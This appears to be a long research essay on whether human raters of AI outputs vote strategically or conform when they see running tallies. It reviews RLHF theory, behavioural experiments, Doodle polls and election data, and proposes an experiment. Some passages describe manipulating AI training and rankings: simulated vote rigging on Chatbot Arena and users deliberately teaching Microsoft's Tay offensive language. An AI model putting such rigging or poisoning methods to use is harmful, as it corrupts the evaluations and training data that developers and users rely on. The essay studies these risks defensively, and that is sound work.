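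On some sites, people also choose what to compare. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that contributors who understand the aggregation rule can influence the result by choosing which comparisons to provide, as well as how to answer them. Visitors who write their own prompts on a public comparison site can choose their comparisons, but paid raters mostly can't because theirs are assigned.

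People don't always vote strategically, even when they have an incentive and the information to do so. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, ran laboratory elections under the Borda count and found surprisingly little manipulation, even among participants who knew they were better informed than the others about everyone's preferences. Manipulation rose significantly when participants also saw how the others had voted. Kube and Puppe conclude that uncertainty plays a key role, and found that concern about unequal payoffs played almost none. This is the best evidence that a display of votes can bring out strategic voting under a Borda-like rule, but it comes from elections, and nobody has repeated the experiment with raters and a reward model.

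Voters can also misreport without benefiting. *Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi, 2015) compared three voting rules in the laboratory. Sincere votes and votes that best served the voter's interests in the situation were both most common under plurality and least common under the Borda count. If raters behave the same way, pooled training could attract false answers that don't help the people who give them.

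### What strategyproof training would cost

Kleine Buening and colleagues asked whether a developer could design RLHF so that no rater gains by misreporting their preferences. In their model, each rater judges a fixed set of response pairs and wants the final policy to score well on their own private reward function, which is a weighted sum of known response features, such as length or politeness. A training method is strategyproof if, whatever the other raters report, a rater does at least as well on average by labeling according to their true weights as by using any other weights.

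They first show that existing methods fail this test, using an example with two raters and two features, which we can call conciseness and citations. Dana cares only about conciseness, and another rater, Eli, cares only about citations. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, while B scores 0.75 on conciseness and 0 on citations. A method that maximises the raters' total satisfaction chooses A, which is worth 0.5 to each of them, for a total of 1, while B is worth 0.75 to Dana and nothing to Eli. If Dana labels as if she disliked citations as much as she likes conciseness, A appears to be worth nothing to her. Its total falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75, so the method chooses B. Dana's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Eli's falls from 0.5 to 0.

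The damage can be much greater. Suppose ten raters each place a weight of 1 on a feature that only A has. Dana wants a different feature, which B has only a trace of. B also has plenty of a third feature that nobody cares about, such as an odd style of heading. If the method allows weights of up to 10, Dana can claim a weight of 10 for the headings. B's apparent total then just exceeds A's, so B wins, and the ten raters lose nearly everything they wanted while Dana gains very little. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that a single strategic rater can cause arbitrarily large misalignment with what the group wants.

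In that example, one rater can claim as much weight as the other ten combined because the method estimates each rater's weights separately and adds them up. In ordinary pooled training, a rater's influence depends on the number and consistency of their labels, so one rater among many equally active ones could not outweigh the rest so easily. The worry about headings is more general, because a few labels from determined raters could set a feature's weight if the other raters have no consistent opinion about it.

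Making the method strategyproof also has a drawback. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if at least three options can win and the rule doesn't use chance, the only strategyproof voting rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their first choice. (The theorem doesn't apply to a vote on a single pair, because only two options can win.) Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem to RLHF by writing an election as a training problem. There is one prompt, and each candidate becomes a response with its own feature. A rater's reward is 1 for their first choice, just under 1 for their second and almost nothing for the rest. Any strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it would have to be a dictatorship or only ever choose between two fixed responses.

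Letting one rater dictate the result and restricting the choice to two responses both do badly in some cases. Suppose the dictator ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The dictator's choice, A, gives a total satisfaction of about 1, while B would have given nearly k. Restricting the choice to two responses fails whenever both are nearly worthless to everyone. Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't help. If every rater has a different favourite but they all share the same second choice, the lottery selects a response that pleases one person, although the shared second choice would have pleased them all.

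In the worst case, then, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total, or a tenth with ten raters. Collecting more data does not raise this limit, because it comes from the raters' conflicting interests and not from uncertainty about what they want.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in theory, a random dictatorship can also lose almost all of the best achievable total when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. It may do much better on real disagreements. When they tested it on choices people had made about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses (the last from Community Alignment), it lost only a limited share of that total, because the extreme pattern didn't arise in any of the four.

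### The median algorithm

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the 1/k bound by adding assumptions. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first fits a separate set of feature weights to each rater's comparisons. Each fit is a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the set of weights that makes that rater's answers most probable. Around each estimate, the algorithm draws a region of other weights consistent with the data. It then takes the median weight across raters for each feature, allowing for all the values in those regions. Finally, it chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of the resulting medians, which is why it is called pessimistic.

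The median resists exaggeration for the same reason as it did with scores from 1 to 10. Suppose Dana wants more citations, but the median rater wants fewer. If she raises her claimed weight from 2 to 10, she is still on the same side of the median, and it doesn't move. If she pretends to dislike citations, she can only push it further the wrong way. When the algorithm knows everyone's reported weights exactly, nobody can gain by misreporting. In practice it has to estimate them from noisy answers, and an error in the estimates can occasionally give a rater a reason to shade the truth. The possible gain has a limit:

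gain from misreporting ≤ constant × κ × √[(d + log(k/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of comparisons per rater, d is the number of features, and δ is the small chance that the bound fails. κ is large when a rater's comparisons provide little information about some of the policies that training could produce. Quadrupling n would halve the limit.

The strongest assumption is that a policy can adjust each feature independently of the others. This rules out the disguised election, where choosing one response means giving up the rest, and with it the case that produced the 1/k bound. The assumption is doubtful for language models, because a response can't be both as short as possible and as thorough as possible. When features trade off against each other, a rater may again gain by lying about one to get more of another.

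The algorithm must also know the relevant features in advance, and rewards must be weighted sums of them. The proof that it comes close to the best policy assumes that the raters' median is a good substitute for their average, which is false if a minority cares far more than the majority. The algorithm also needs a lot of data from each rater. One term in the bound on lost satisfaction grows with the number of raters, and keeping that term steady when the number doubles takes about four times as many comparisons from each rater. A dataset in which hundreds of raters each judge a few items would not have enough comparisons per rater.

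Even so, the algorithm suggests that recording which rater gave each label is useful, because the developer can then limit any one person's influence. A developer who pools the labels anonymously can't tell whether a thousand labels came from one rater or a thousand.

### One label among many thousands

One objection is that these examples are too small. Dana was the tenth rater on one item, while real reward models learn from tens of thousands of comparisons or more. One label will almost never change how the final model behaves, so a rater seems to have little reason to lie.

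The objection is convincing for a single label in a large and varied dataset. Dana's false preference for C might make A the winner on her own item, but she couldn't predict or see its effect on the model, because thousands of other pairs affect the same parameters. Crowd workers often compromised in online polls where their votes hardly ever decided the result, so a weak incentive doesn't rule out strategic votes, although it can't explain them.

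However, a single rater's vote often decides the label itself. On a panel of five with majority rule, the fifth rater decides the result whenever the first four have split evenly, and a running tally shows the fifth rater when that has happened. If each of the four is equally likely to choose either response, an even split happens 37.5% of the time. If each has an 80% chance of choosing the same response, it still happens 15% of the time.

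Those labels add up if one person provides many of them. Suppose 100 raters share 40,000 items, with five votes per item. Each rater casts 2,000 votes and decides somewhere between 300 and 750 labels, roughly 1–2% of the dataset. If a rater always misreports in the same direction, for instance by marking down every response that cites a certain newspaper, the reward model receives hundreds of consistent labels on a point that the rest of the data may barely cover. The strategic raters in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model misreport consistently in this way across a whole set of answers. Several raters with the same aim would have even more influence.

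A few labels can also matter when two scores are nearly equal. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Chatbot Arena and similar leaderboards, which use the Bradley–Terry model to rank chatbots by visitors' votes. The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two closely ranked chatbots, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the scores. Removing 0.003% of the votes, equivalent to one or two in a dataset of 50,000, changed which chatbot came first on Chatbot Arena.

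Huang and colleagues chose those votes using the whole dataset, so their result is a worst case. A random visitor's vote would be very unlikely to have the same effect. How fragile a ranking was depended on the gaps between scores. Rankings from MT-bench, a test with expert raters and carefully written prompts, were notably harder to overturn. A leaderboard gives each chatbot one score, whereas a reward model must score responses it has never seen, so a change in first place doesn't translate directly into a change in what a language model learns.

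A strategic rater would need to know where the near-ties are. A public leaderboard shows them, but the tally on a single item shows only the votes on that item, not the scores of a reward model that the developer may not have trained yet. Dana can see that her vote will decide the label, but she can't tell whether the label will affect the model.

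## Do raters care what the model learns?

A rater who can't trace the effect of one label may still want to influence the model. Nobody has measured how many do. The closest evidence comes from people who were told their choices would train an AI, and from people who adjust their clicks to steer the recommendations they get. Many in both groups changed their behaviour, but mostly without misreporting an opinion. Paid raters may also care about what earns them money, which can have nothing to do with the model.

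### Turning down money to train an AI

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low offers as unfair. Participants who were told that their decisions would train an AI to make proposals rejected more unfair offers than those who were told nothing about training.

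An earlier paper from the same team, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), describes two experiments of this kind. Each participant responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from another participant. The offers ran from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair. In the training groups, the screen showed a webcam icon and a reminder that the AI would learn from the response.

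The table shows how many standard deviations acceptance of unfair offers fell below the control group's, estimated from the paper's test statistics. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Group told it was training an AI | People in training and control groups | Fall in acceptance of unfair offers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, would meet the AI later | 110 and 103 | 0.36 |
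| Second experiment, would meet the AI later | 127 and 101 | 0.62 |
| Second experiment, only others would meet it | 107 and 101 | 0.69 |

Participants did lose money by rejecting unfair offers, but very little. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, WashU's account of the research, puts the cost of fairness at "a few bucks", which is roughly the face value of the offers. But in the 2023 experiments, participants received a bonus of only 5% of their earnings from one randomly drawn round. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost 15 cents if that round was drawn, and about 0.6 cents on average. If every amount was offered equally often, a person who rejected all the unfair offers gave up about 5 cents in expected bonus compared with someone who accepted everything.

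Rejecting unfair offers could have been a good investment for participants who expected to meet the AI again. The bonus rate would rise to 15% in the later session, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 would earn them 45 cents more on the round that counted. One group in the second experiment did not have this motive, because they had been told that only other people would face the AI they trained. They rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to benefit. Treiman and colleagues note that this group may have hoped strangers would train a fair AI for them in return, but nothing guaranteed it.

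This supports the prediction that raters vote strategically. A rater paid a flat fee loses no money by casting a compromise vote, so if people will pay even a few cents to shape an AI that only strangers will use, mild concern about the model might be enough to motivate one.

### A habit that outlasts its purpose

The researchers also invited participants back and told them their choices would no longer train an AI. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, a republished newspaper report, participants returned two or three days later and played as they had in the first session, which had taken only about five minutes. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit.

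A person who rejects offers only to train an AI should stop when the training stops. Those who continued may have wanted to be consistent or come to see low offers as less acceptable. Either way, they were no longer acting to change what an AI learned. If raters form habits as easily, some might keep answering as they did when the tally was visible, even after a developer hides it halfway through a project.

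Another possible explanation for the original change is that people wanted to look fair while being watched. In one experiment, the team removed the webcam icon and participants in the training group still gave up money, so the icon is an unlikely cause. However, participants still knew that researchers would see their choices.

The team didn't ask participants why they rejected the offers. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, told WashU that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

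### Did they think it through?

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested this by reversing the AI's role. In three experiments, some participants learned that they were training an AI to respond to proposals that they or other participants would make in a later session. For example, a participant who accepts an offer of $2 keeps the $2 and also teaches the AI that $2 is acceptable, so she can later offer it $2 and keep the other $8.

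Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. This weakens the case for strategic voting, because people who cast a compromise vote have to think one step ahead about its effect. It also fits the results of Tal and colleagues' online polls, in which crowd workers compromised at much the same rate whether or not their votes had a real chance of affecting the outcome.

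But the experiments compared intuition with only one kind of deliberation, working out how to earn the most money. Strategic voting doesn't require selfishness. Someone who wanted AI systems to stand up to unfair treatment might think carefully about the consequences and still reject the $2. The result is therefore evidence against raters calculating their own gain, but weaker evidence against raters deliberately voting to promote a cause.

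The game also differs from the rating task in that rejecting an unfair offer isn't a false report. A person who needs the money may accept $2 while thinking the offer is a disgrace. When she hears that an AI will learn from her, she may decide to act on her opinion instead, and her choice then reflects more accurately how she thinks the AI should behave. Raters who judge chatbot answers are already asked for that opinion, so caring about the model would usually lead them to answer carefully and honestly. It would lead them to vote strategically only if they believed an honest answer would produce a worse result, and nothing in these experiments put participants in that position. They saw no votes from other people, and the researchers did not tell them how the AI would learn.

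### Liking a song you hate

People sometimes give false feedback to get a better result from an algorithm. Lauren Treiman told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, whose report GovTech republished, that she got the idea for the experiments from her habit of swiping quickly past certain videos so that social media would show her fewer like them.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues studied this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), using a music player they built. They analysed the behaviour of 657 people, who each listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip songs. Every participant heard a random selection from the same pool, so differences in behaviour could not come from better or worse recommendations. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give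 more weight to how long they spent on each song.

The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for the second. People in the second group also used the like and dislike buttons less than people who had received no information about the algorithm, even though their instructions never mentioned the buttons. This suggests that participants weren't just following hints in the instructions. They apparently had a theory of what the algorithm learned from and focused their effort on that.

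In a separate comparison more relevant to raters, the researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the rest that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Those expecting recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs on average, skipped more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each one. The increase in likes and dislikes was 4.7 among people who used music recommendations more than once a week and 1.5 among less frequent users. People with more to gain seem to have worked harder at training the algorithm.

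Contractors who rate answers for a general-purpose chatbot are closer to the group whose data served everybody, so this evidence suggests they would put less effort into steering the model than people who are training something for themselves. Treiman's ultimatum players, however, gave up as much for strangers as for themselves. Perhaps this is because unfairness offends people whoever suffers it, whereas few people care much what music a stranger hears. If so, raters would be more likely to try to influence a model on moral questions than on style.

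Pressing a button more often is not dishonest, but some participants did report giving false feedback. The clearest examples come from a survey after the experiment, in which Cen and colleagues asked whether people ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted similar music. Another withheld likes from songs they enjoyed so that their feed wouldn't fill up with the same artists. Both closely resemble strategic voting, since the person misreports their view of one item to get a better overall result.

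About 47% of participants described adjusting their behaviour in this way on the platforms they use, 28% said they did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. These percentages are rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share counted as strategic varied widely between sessions (standard deviation 19 percentage points). The definition of strategic behaviour also included honest behaviour, such as quickly clicking away from something uninteresting so that the algorithm wouldn't record it as interest.

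People can learn to use misleading feedback more easily with a recommender than in a rating project. A listener who presses "like" on a song they dislike may hear the effect within minutes and can try something else if that doesn't work. A rater's votes are combined with thousands of others, and the finished model may not appear for months. The survey shows that many people are willing to give misleading feedback when they think it will help, but it probably overstates how often raters would try.

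### When agreement pays

Paid raters also have a financial reason to vote against their own opinion. If a project pays a bonus for agreeing with the other raters, or drops people who disagree too often, a running tally shows them which answer is likely to earn them more.

Suppose five raters choose between two responses, A and B, and each earns a 5-cent bonus for matching the final majority. Dana prefers B and believes each of the other raters has a 60% chance of agreeing with her. If she votes without seeing the tally, a vote for B matches the majority whenever at least two of the other four choose B, which happens 82% of the time, while a vote for A matches 52% of the time. Now suppose she votes third and sees two votes for A. A third vote for A would settle the result and guarantee her the bonus. If she votes for B, she gets the bonus only if both remaining raters also choose B, which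 has a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6).

| What Dana sees | Expected bonus if she votes for B, her real preference | Expected bonus if she votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| No tally | 4.1 cents | 2.6 cents |
| Two votes for A, none for B | 1.8 cents | 5.0 cents |

The same bonus rewards her for honesty when the votes are hidden and for copying when they are visible. The 36% is also generous to B, because the last two raters would see the tally too and have the same reason to follow it. (A blind agreement bonus has its own weakness, which is that a rater who knows her taste is unusual does better by guessing what other people like. Some payment schemes try to correct for this.)

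Keeping the work can matter far more to a rater than a bonus. Suppose Dana earns $800 a month from the project and thinks that one more disagreement with the majority raises her chance of losing the work by one in a thousand. That disagreement costs her 80 cents on average, or 16 times the bonus. She can make this estimate without knowing the project's real rules. Coyne notes that developers commonly check how well raters agree. A rater who doesn't know the threshold may prefer to keep her agreement well above it.

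Even a flat fee gives raters some reason to copy the tally. At 50 cents a comparison, a rater who takes three minutes to read both responses earns $10 an hour. One who copies the tally and finishes in a minute earns $30, and a check based on agreement would not detect the copying.

A rater who copies the majority for a bonus isn't voting strategically in the sense used here, because she isn't trying to change which response wins. Dana would copy the majority for money even if three earlier votes had already settled the label. If she were the fifth rater and the first four had split evenly, her own vote would create the majority, so she would earn the bonus either way and could vote honestly without losing money. Pay for agreement therefore gives raters the most reason to misreport their views when their votes can't affect the label, which is when a strategic voter has the least reason to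 do so. It can still distort the data, because Dana's third vote for A settles an item that later raters might have decided the other way, and any reward model trained on vote shares will be trained on a vote that doesn't reflect her view.

### Public rankings and the people who want to move them

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, have a more direct reason to care about results, because their votes decide the ranking. Arena invites people to "join the community shaping the public leaderboard". Some visitors may vote only because they enjoy comparing chatbots, but the ranking is public, so they can see whether their favourite is ahead.

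Some people also bet money on the ranking. The contract *will mistral ai have the top ai model on december 31*, on the betting site Polymarket, depended on which company led the ranking at the end of 2025. It attracted 531 traders and $447,000 in trading. People were still betting on the ranking in 2026, in a similar Polymarket market called *Best AI model on June 20*. These markets give traders a reason to influence the votes, but they are not evidence that any trader has done so.

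Researchers have tested how much damage such a person could do, using copies of the data to avoid corrupting the real ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) started from about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that hundreds of new votes could improve a chosen model's position. The most efficient methods also used votes on pairs that did not include that model. Those votes help for much the same reason that Dana's false answer about B and C helped A, which is that the Bradley–Terry model links all the scores. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated, also by simulation, that about a thousand votes could shift the ranking if the site had no defences against bots and similar attacks. Its researchers worked with Chatbot Arena's developers to add some.

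These simulations show what a determined voter could achieve, but there seems to be no well-documented case of real volunteers casting false votes to move a public AI ranking. The best-known dispute was over a company's submission. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that the version of Meta's Llama 4 that topped the ranking in 2025 was not the version Meta released. Meta had influenced the ranking through the model it submitted, and the visitors who voted for that model may have been sincere.

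In 2016, Twitter users deliberately trained Microsoft's chatbot Tay to behave badly. Tay learned from its conversations, and users set out to teach it racist, sexist and antisemitic language. As Treiman and colleagues recall, Microsoft shut the account down within 16 hours of its launch. These users weren't voting and had no tally, but they could see Tay's replies almost at once. They had both a motive and quick evidence that their efforts were working, a combination that raters on commissioned datasets seldom have.

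### Who has a stake

Most paid contractors probably care more about the next payment than the finished model, so they are the group most likely to copy a tally for money and least likely to study it for ways to change the result. Specialists may be an exception. A nurse who rates medical answers might care a great deal whether a model learns to recommend a dangerous dose. If the safest answer had no votes, she might vote for the second safest to stop the dangerous one from winning. She would be voting strategically for a good reason, and the developer might welcome the result but would be misled about which answer she thought best.

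Volunteers are more likely to care, since they are unpaid. The people who built OpenAssistant's dataset presumably wanted a good open chatbot. That is mostly a reason to rate honestly, and volunteers have a reason to vote strategically only when they think others are getting an important question wrong. Users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to their own chatbot resemble Cen's listeners if they think the feedback will change the answers they personally receive, and they may well exaggerate. Most have little reason to rate at all if they think their feedback just goes into a general training set.

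Campaigners, company supporters and people with bets to win have the strongest motive to misreport. They are probably a small share of raters, but a few of them could cast many votes, all in the same direction. Hiding the tally wouldn't remove their motive, because they already know which side they are on, but it would make it harder for them to find items where one more vote could change the label.

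## How to tell a strategic vote from a conforming one

A single vote, such as Dana's switch from C to B, rarely reveals the voter's motive. Inferring the motive requires comparing many votes from people who saw earlier votes with many from people who didn't. The comparison shows which options gain support when people can see a tally, which lose it, and whether the gains are largest where one more vote could change the result.

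### Scheduling polls with open and hidden votes

The largest comparison of this kind comes from Doodle, a website that helps groups find a time to meet. The organiser lists possible slots, and each participant ticks the ones that suit them. In an open poll, participants can see what everyone before them ticked, with names attached. In a hidden poll, they see only their own answers. *Strategic Voting Behavior in Doodle Polls* (Zou, Meir and Parkes, 2015) analysed 345,297 open polls and 7,390 hidden ones that people in the US created over three months in 2011.

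Participants ticked 53% of slots on average in open polls and 39% in hidden ones. To see where the extra ticks went, the researchers looked at the eleventh person to answer each poll and grouped the slots by how many of the first ten had ticked them. Both very popular slots and slots that almost nobody had ticked got more ticks in open polls than in hidden ones. Slots with four or five ticks out of ten were ticked about equally often in both.

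Herding alone would lead people to add ticks to popular slots and withhold them from unpopular ones. Zou and colleagues expected both effects, but found that people added ticks to unpopular slots instead of withholding them.

Simple strategic voting doesn't predict the difference between hopeless and middling slots either. Under one well-known strategy for this kind of vote, the leader rule, a voter ticks every slot she prefers to the current leader, and ticks the leader only if she prefers it to the runner-up. Suppose Tuesday leads, Thursday is second, and Dana likes Friday best, then Tuesday, then Thursday. She ticks Friday and Tuesday whether Friday has five ticks so far or none, so the rule treats hopeless and middling slots alike. When Zou and colleagues simulated voters who followed it, middling slots gained ticks along with the rest. They also ruled out laziness, because people who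 didn't bother to check their diaries for hopeless slots would tick fewer of them, not more.

The next table is evidence against the possibility that the two gains came from different people, with some joining the majority and others voting for slots nobody else wanted. It covers only people who responded eleventh and ticked a slot that all ten earlier participants had ticked, and it gives the chance that they also ticked another slot.

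| Earlier ticks for the other slot, out of ten | Open polls | Hidden polls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 5% |
| 1 | 20% | 9% |
| 4 | 44% | 55% |
| 5 | 51% | 66% |
| 8 | 70% | 69% |
| 9 | 76% | 76% |

In open polls, people who backed the unanimous favourite were more likely to also tick slots that had no chance of winning, and less likely to tick moderately popular ones.

Zou and colleagues propose "social voting" as the explanation. Each participant sorts the time slots into convenient, possible but inconvenient, and impossible. She ticks all the convenient ones and none of the impossible ones. Among the inconvenient ones, she ticks those that are very popular, because the meeting will probably happen then and she wants to be helpful or to have everyone there. She also ticks those that are very unpopular, because ticking more slots makes her look flexible and the meeting is unlikely to happen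 at those times.

Simulated voters who followed this rule reproduced the pattern, but this is limited support because the researchers devised the rule to explain the pattern and tuned the simulation to match the average number of ticks in real open polls. In *Doodle Poll Games*, Obraztsova, Polukarov and colleagues (2017) asked whether the behaviour would make sense for people who care mostly about the meeting time and slightly about looking cooperative. If every extra tick makes a person look a little better, the theory wrongly predicts that almost everyone will tick almost every slot. It works if the benefit stops after a certain number of ticks, because people then do best by ticking their favourite slots and using their remaining ticks on the least popular ones. This explains the extra ticks on hopeless slots, but not obviously those on popular ones.

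A voter may also want to look cooperative, which is neither a strategic motive nor a conforming one. A participant who ticks a time slot that has no chance of winning, just to seem flexible, isn't trying to improve the result or follow the majority. This motive should be weaker among raters who see only anonymous counts, because they have no colleagues to impress, but showing raters' names beside their votes could introduce it.

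The main weakness of the study is that Doodle's organisers chose whether to make each poll open or hidden. Zou and colleagues state as a key assumption that both kinds of poll served similar events, but about 33% of the hidden polls had 11 or more participants, compared with 9% of the open ones. The patterns held when the researchers compared polls with the same numbers of participants and slots, but that can't correct for differences nobody recorded. If organisers hid the votes for formal meetings of busy strangers and left them open for dinners with friends, some of the gap between 39% and 53% comes from the type of event rather than from seeing votes. The dip in the middle is harder to explain this way, because busier participants would more naturally tick fewer slots of every kind.

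### Elections with nobody to block

When an election result is very close, the ranking of the top candidates is nearly random, which researchers could not arrange in a real election. Granzier, Pons and Tricaud (2019), in *Coordination and Bandwagon Effects*, used 22,557 races from French local and parliamentary elections, in which the leading candidates from a first round face each other again a week later. They compared candidates who had narrowly finished first with those who had narrowly finished second. These candidates are about equally popular and differ mainly in which one voters saw at the top.

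Coming first instead of second in the first round raised a candidate's chance of winning the second round by 5.8 percentage points. Strategic voting and conformity could both explain this, and comparing races with different numbers of qualifying candidates helps separate them. When a third candidate is still in the race, supporters of the top two may need to unite behind one of them, and they can use the ranking to choose which. When only two candidates qualify, there is nobody to unite against, so a strategic voter votes for whichever of the two she prefers.

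| Who qualified for the second round | Gain in the chance of winning from coming first, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only two candidates | 5.9 |
| Three or more | 5.3 |
| Three or more, with the third less than 5 points behind the second | 9.9 |
| Three or more, with the third less than 2.5 points behind the second | 15.0 |

The gain grew as the third candidate became a greater threat, as we would expect if people were coordinating. But there was still a gain when there was no third candidate. Part of it arose because left-wing parties often agree that whichever of their candidates finishes lower will withdraw. Among candidates who stayed in, Granzier and colleagues estimated that coming first still added between 1.0 and 1.9 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote. They attribute this to a bandwagon effect, in which voters want to be on the winning side.

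They also argue that voters were not learning from each other. After a near-tie, the order of the top two reveals almost nothing about what other people think of them, and most newspaper reports included the vote shares or mentioned how close the race had been. If voters had been learning, the order should have influenced them less when they already knew the candidates, but the gain was about as large for incumbents as for newcomers.

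The bandwagon effect was concentrated in races between two candidates from the same political camp, where coming first added between 7.5 and 18.6 points to the vote share. When the candidates came from different camps, it added 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Voters apparently joined the winning side when doing so meant giving up little. Two competent answers from similar chatbots are more like allied candidates than opponents, so a tally might influence raters most when they find the answers hard to separate. An experiment that used only pairs with an obvious winner could miss the effect.

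Pairs of responses can serve the same purpose in a rating experiment as two-candidate races do in France. When a majority vote decides a single pair, strategy can't explain a shift towards the leader. If the shift changes when raters have more responses to choose from and the top two are close, the change may be strategic.

### Ratings that move away from the average

Averaged scores provide a sharper test, because the two motives push a rating in opposite directions. Suppose k people have rated a response, their mean is m, and Dana, the last rater, thinks it deserves a score of t. If she wants the final mean to equal t, her rating x has to satisfy km + x = (k + 1)t. That gives:

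x = t + k(t − m)

Her rating is therefore further from the mean than her honest one, by k times the gap between her view and the mean. A conforming rater moves part of the way towards the mean. The table shows both ratings for a response that Dana thinks deserves a 6 out of 10, after four earlier ratings. It assumes that a conforming rater moves 40% of the way to the mean on average.

| Running mean on display | Sincere rating | Strategic rating | Conforming rating |
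|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 8 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6.5 | 6 | 4 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 6.4 |

Once the mean passes 6, a strategic rater scores the response lower than she believes it deserves, and a conforming rater scores it higher.

Columbia Business School's *How Much Should We Trust Online Ratings* describes research that similarly divides online reviewers into "compensating" reviewers, who exaggerate to shift the average, and "herding" reviewers, who go along with it. There is evidence for both. *Social Influence in Online Reviews* (Di Lizia, 2024) used a 2019 redesign of the games store Steam, which made earlier ratings less visible, and found that users' ratings depended on the average rating. By contrast, *Opinion formation under costly expression* (Wu and Huberman, 2010) found that later opinions online tended to differ sharply from earlier ones, which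 made the average less extreme. *Was this review helpful to you?* (Sipos, Ghosh and Joachims, 2014) reported that Amazon customers' votes on whether a review is helpful depend on the review's context.

Reviews are poor evidence of motive, however, because people choose whether to write them. Someone who hated a product with an average rating of 4.5 stars has more reason to write a review than someone who agrees with the rating. Later reviews could therefore contradict earlier ones even if every reviewer were honest. This problem doesn't arise with raters who have to score whatever they receive.

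Raters could also move away from the mean without voting strategically. A rater who sees a mean of 8 and then reads a mediocre response may be disappointed and honestly think it worse than she otherwise would. Changing the aggregation rule would help tell the two apart. If the developer announces that the score will be the median of an odd number of ratings, strategic raters who want an accurate score should stop exaggerating, while disappointed raters would rate as before.

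Averages can also hide both motives. In the table, when the displayed mean rises from 5 to 7, a strategic rating falls by 8 points and a conforming one rises by 0.8. One strategic rater would therefore cancel out ten conforming ones, and a researcher would see the tally's effect in the spread of the ratings but not in their average.

### What to look for in each format

The next table applies the same reasoning to the main rating formats. It assumes that raters know the aggregation rule and that strategic raters care which response does well.

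| Format and rule | If raters vote strategically | If raters conform |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, majority decides | The tally has no effect | The leader gains, most of all when its lead is large |
| Best of four, most votes wins | Responses with no chance lose votes to the top two, and the runner-up can gain | The leader gains and every other response loses, including the runner-up |
| Scale, mean decides | Ratings move away from the running mean | Ratings move towards the running mean |
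| Scale, median of an odd number decides | The tally has no effect on a rater who wants an accurate score | Ratings move towards the running median |
| Several pairs per prompt, pooled | Raters mark down their favourite's closest rival, even against weak responses | Raters side with the leader of each pair |

When raters pick the best of four responses, the runner-up's share of the vote helps distinguish strategic voting from conformity. Suppose 40% of blind raters choose A, 35% choose B, 15% choose C and 10% choose D. The last rater then sees a tally in which A leads B by one vote and neither C nor D can win. Supporters of C and D who prefer A to B have no reason to switch, because A will win without them. Those who prefer B to A can force a tie by voting for B. If half of the C and D supporters prefer B to A, and half of those switch, B's share rises from 35% to about 41% and A's stays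 at 40%. If three raters in ten copy the leader and the rest vote sincerely, A's share rises to 58% and B's falls to about 25%.

This test doesn't require knowing each rater's true preference. In the laboratory polls, researchers could identify compromise votes because they had assigned the preferences themselves. With real raters, the vote shares among those who see no tally can substitute for that knowledge, provided that raters are randomly assigned to see a tally or not.

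### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have run such a test on people who rate AI outputs. Researchers would first collect blind votes from a large group of raters. Each rater in the tally group would then see nine of those votes, drawn at random for that rater and item, and cast the tenth. The ten votes would decide the label, with a coin toss for ties. The rater could therefore know exactly how much her vote counts, and the researchers wouldn't need invented numbers like those Eickhoff used in the first part of the relevance study.

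Random draws also separate a response's popularity from its quality. If 60% of blind raters prefer the first response in a pair, the second will still lead in about 27% of draws of nine blind votes. For the same item, some raters would see the first response leading and others the second, and any difference between the two groups' votes beyond chance would come from the tally.

The researchers should also draw nine votes for each blind rater, keep them off the screen, and record how often the rater chooses the response that leads in those votes. Better responses tend to lead, so blind raters will often agree with the leader without seeing the tally. In Doodle's hidden polls, too, participants' ticks were positively correlated with earlier ones that they couldn't see. The effect of the display is the difference between the tally group's rate of agreement with the leader and the blind group's.

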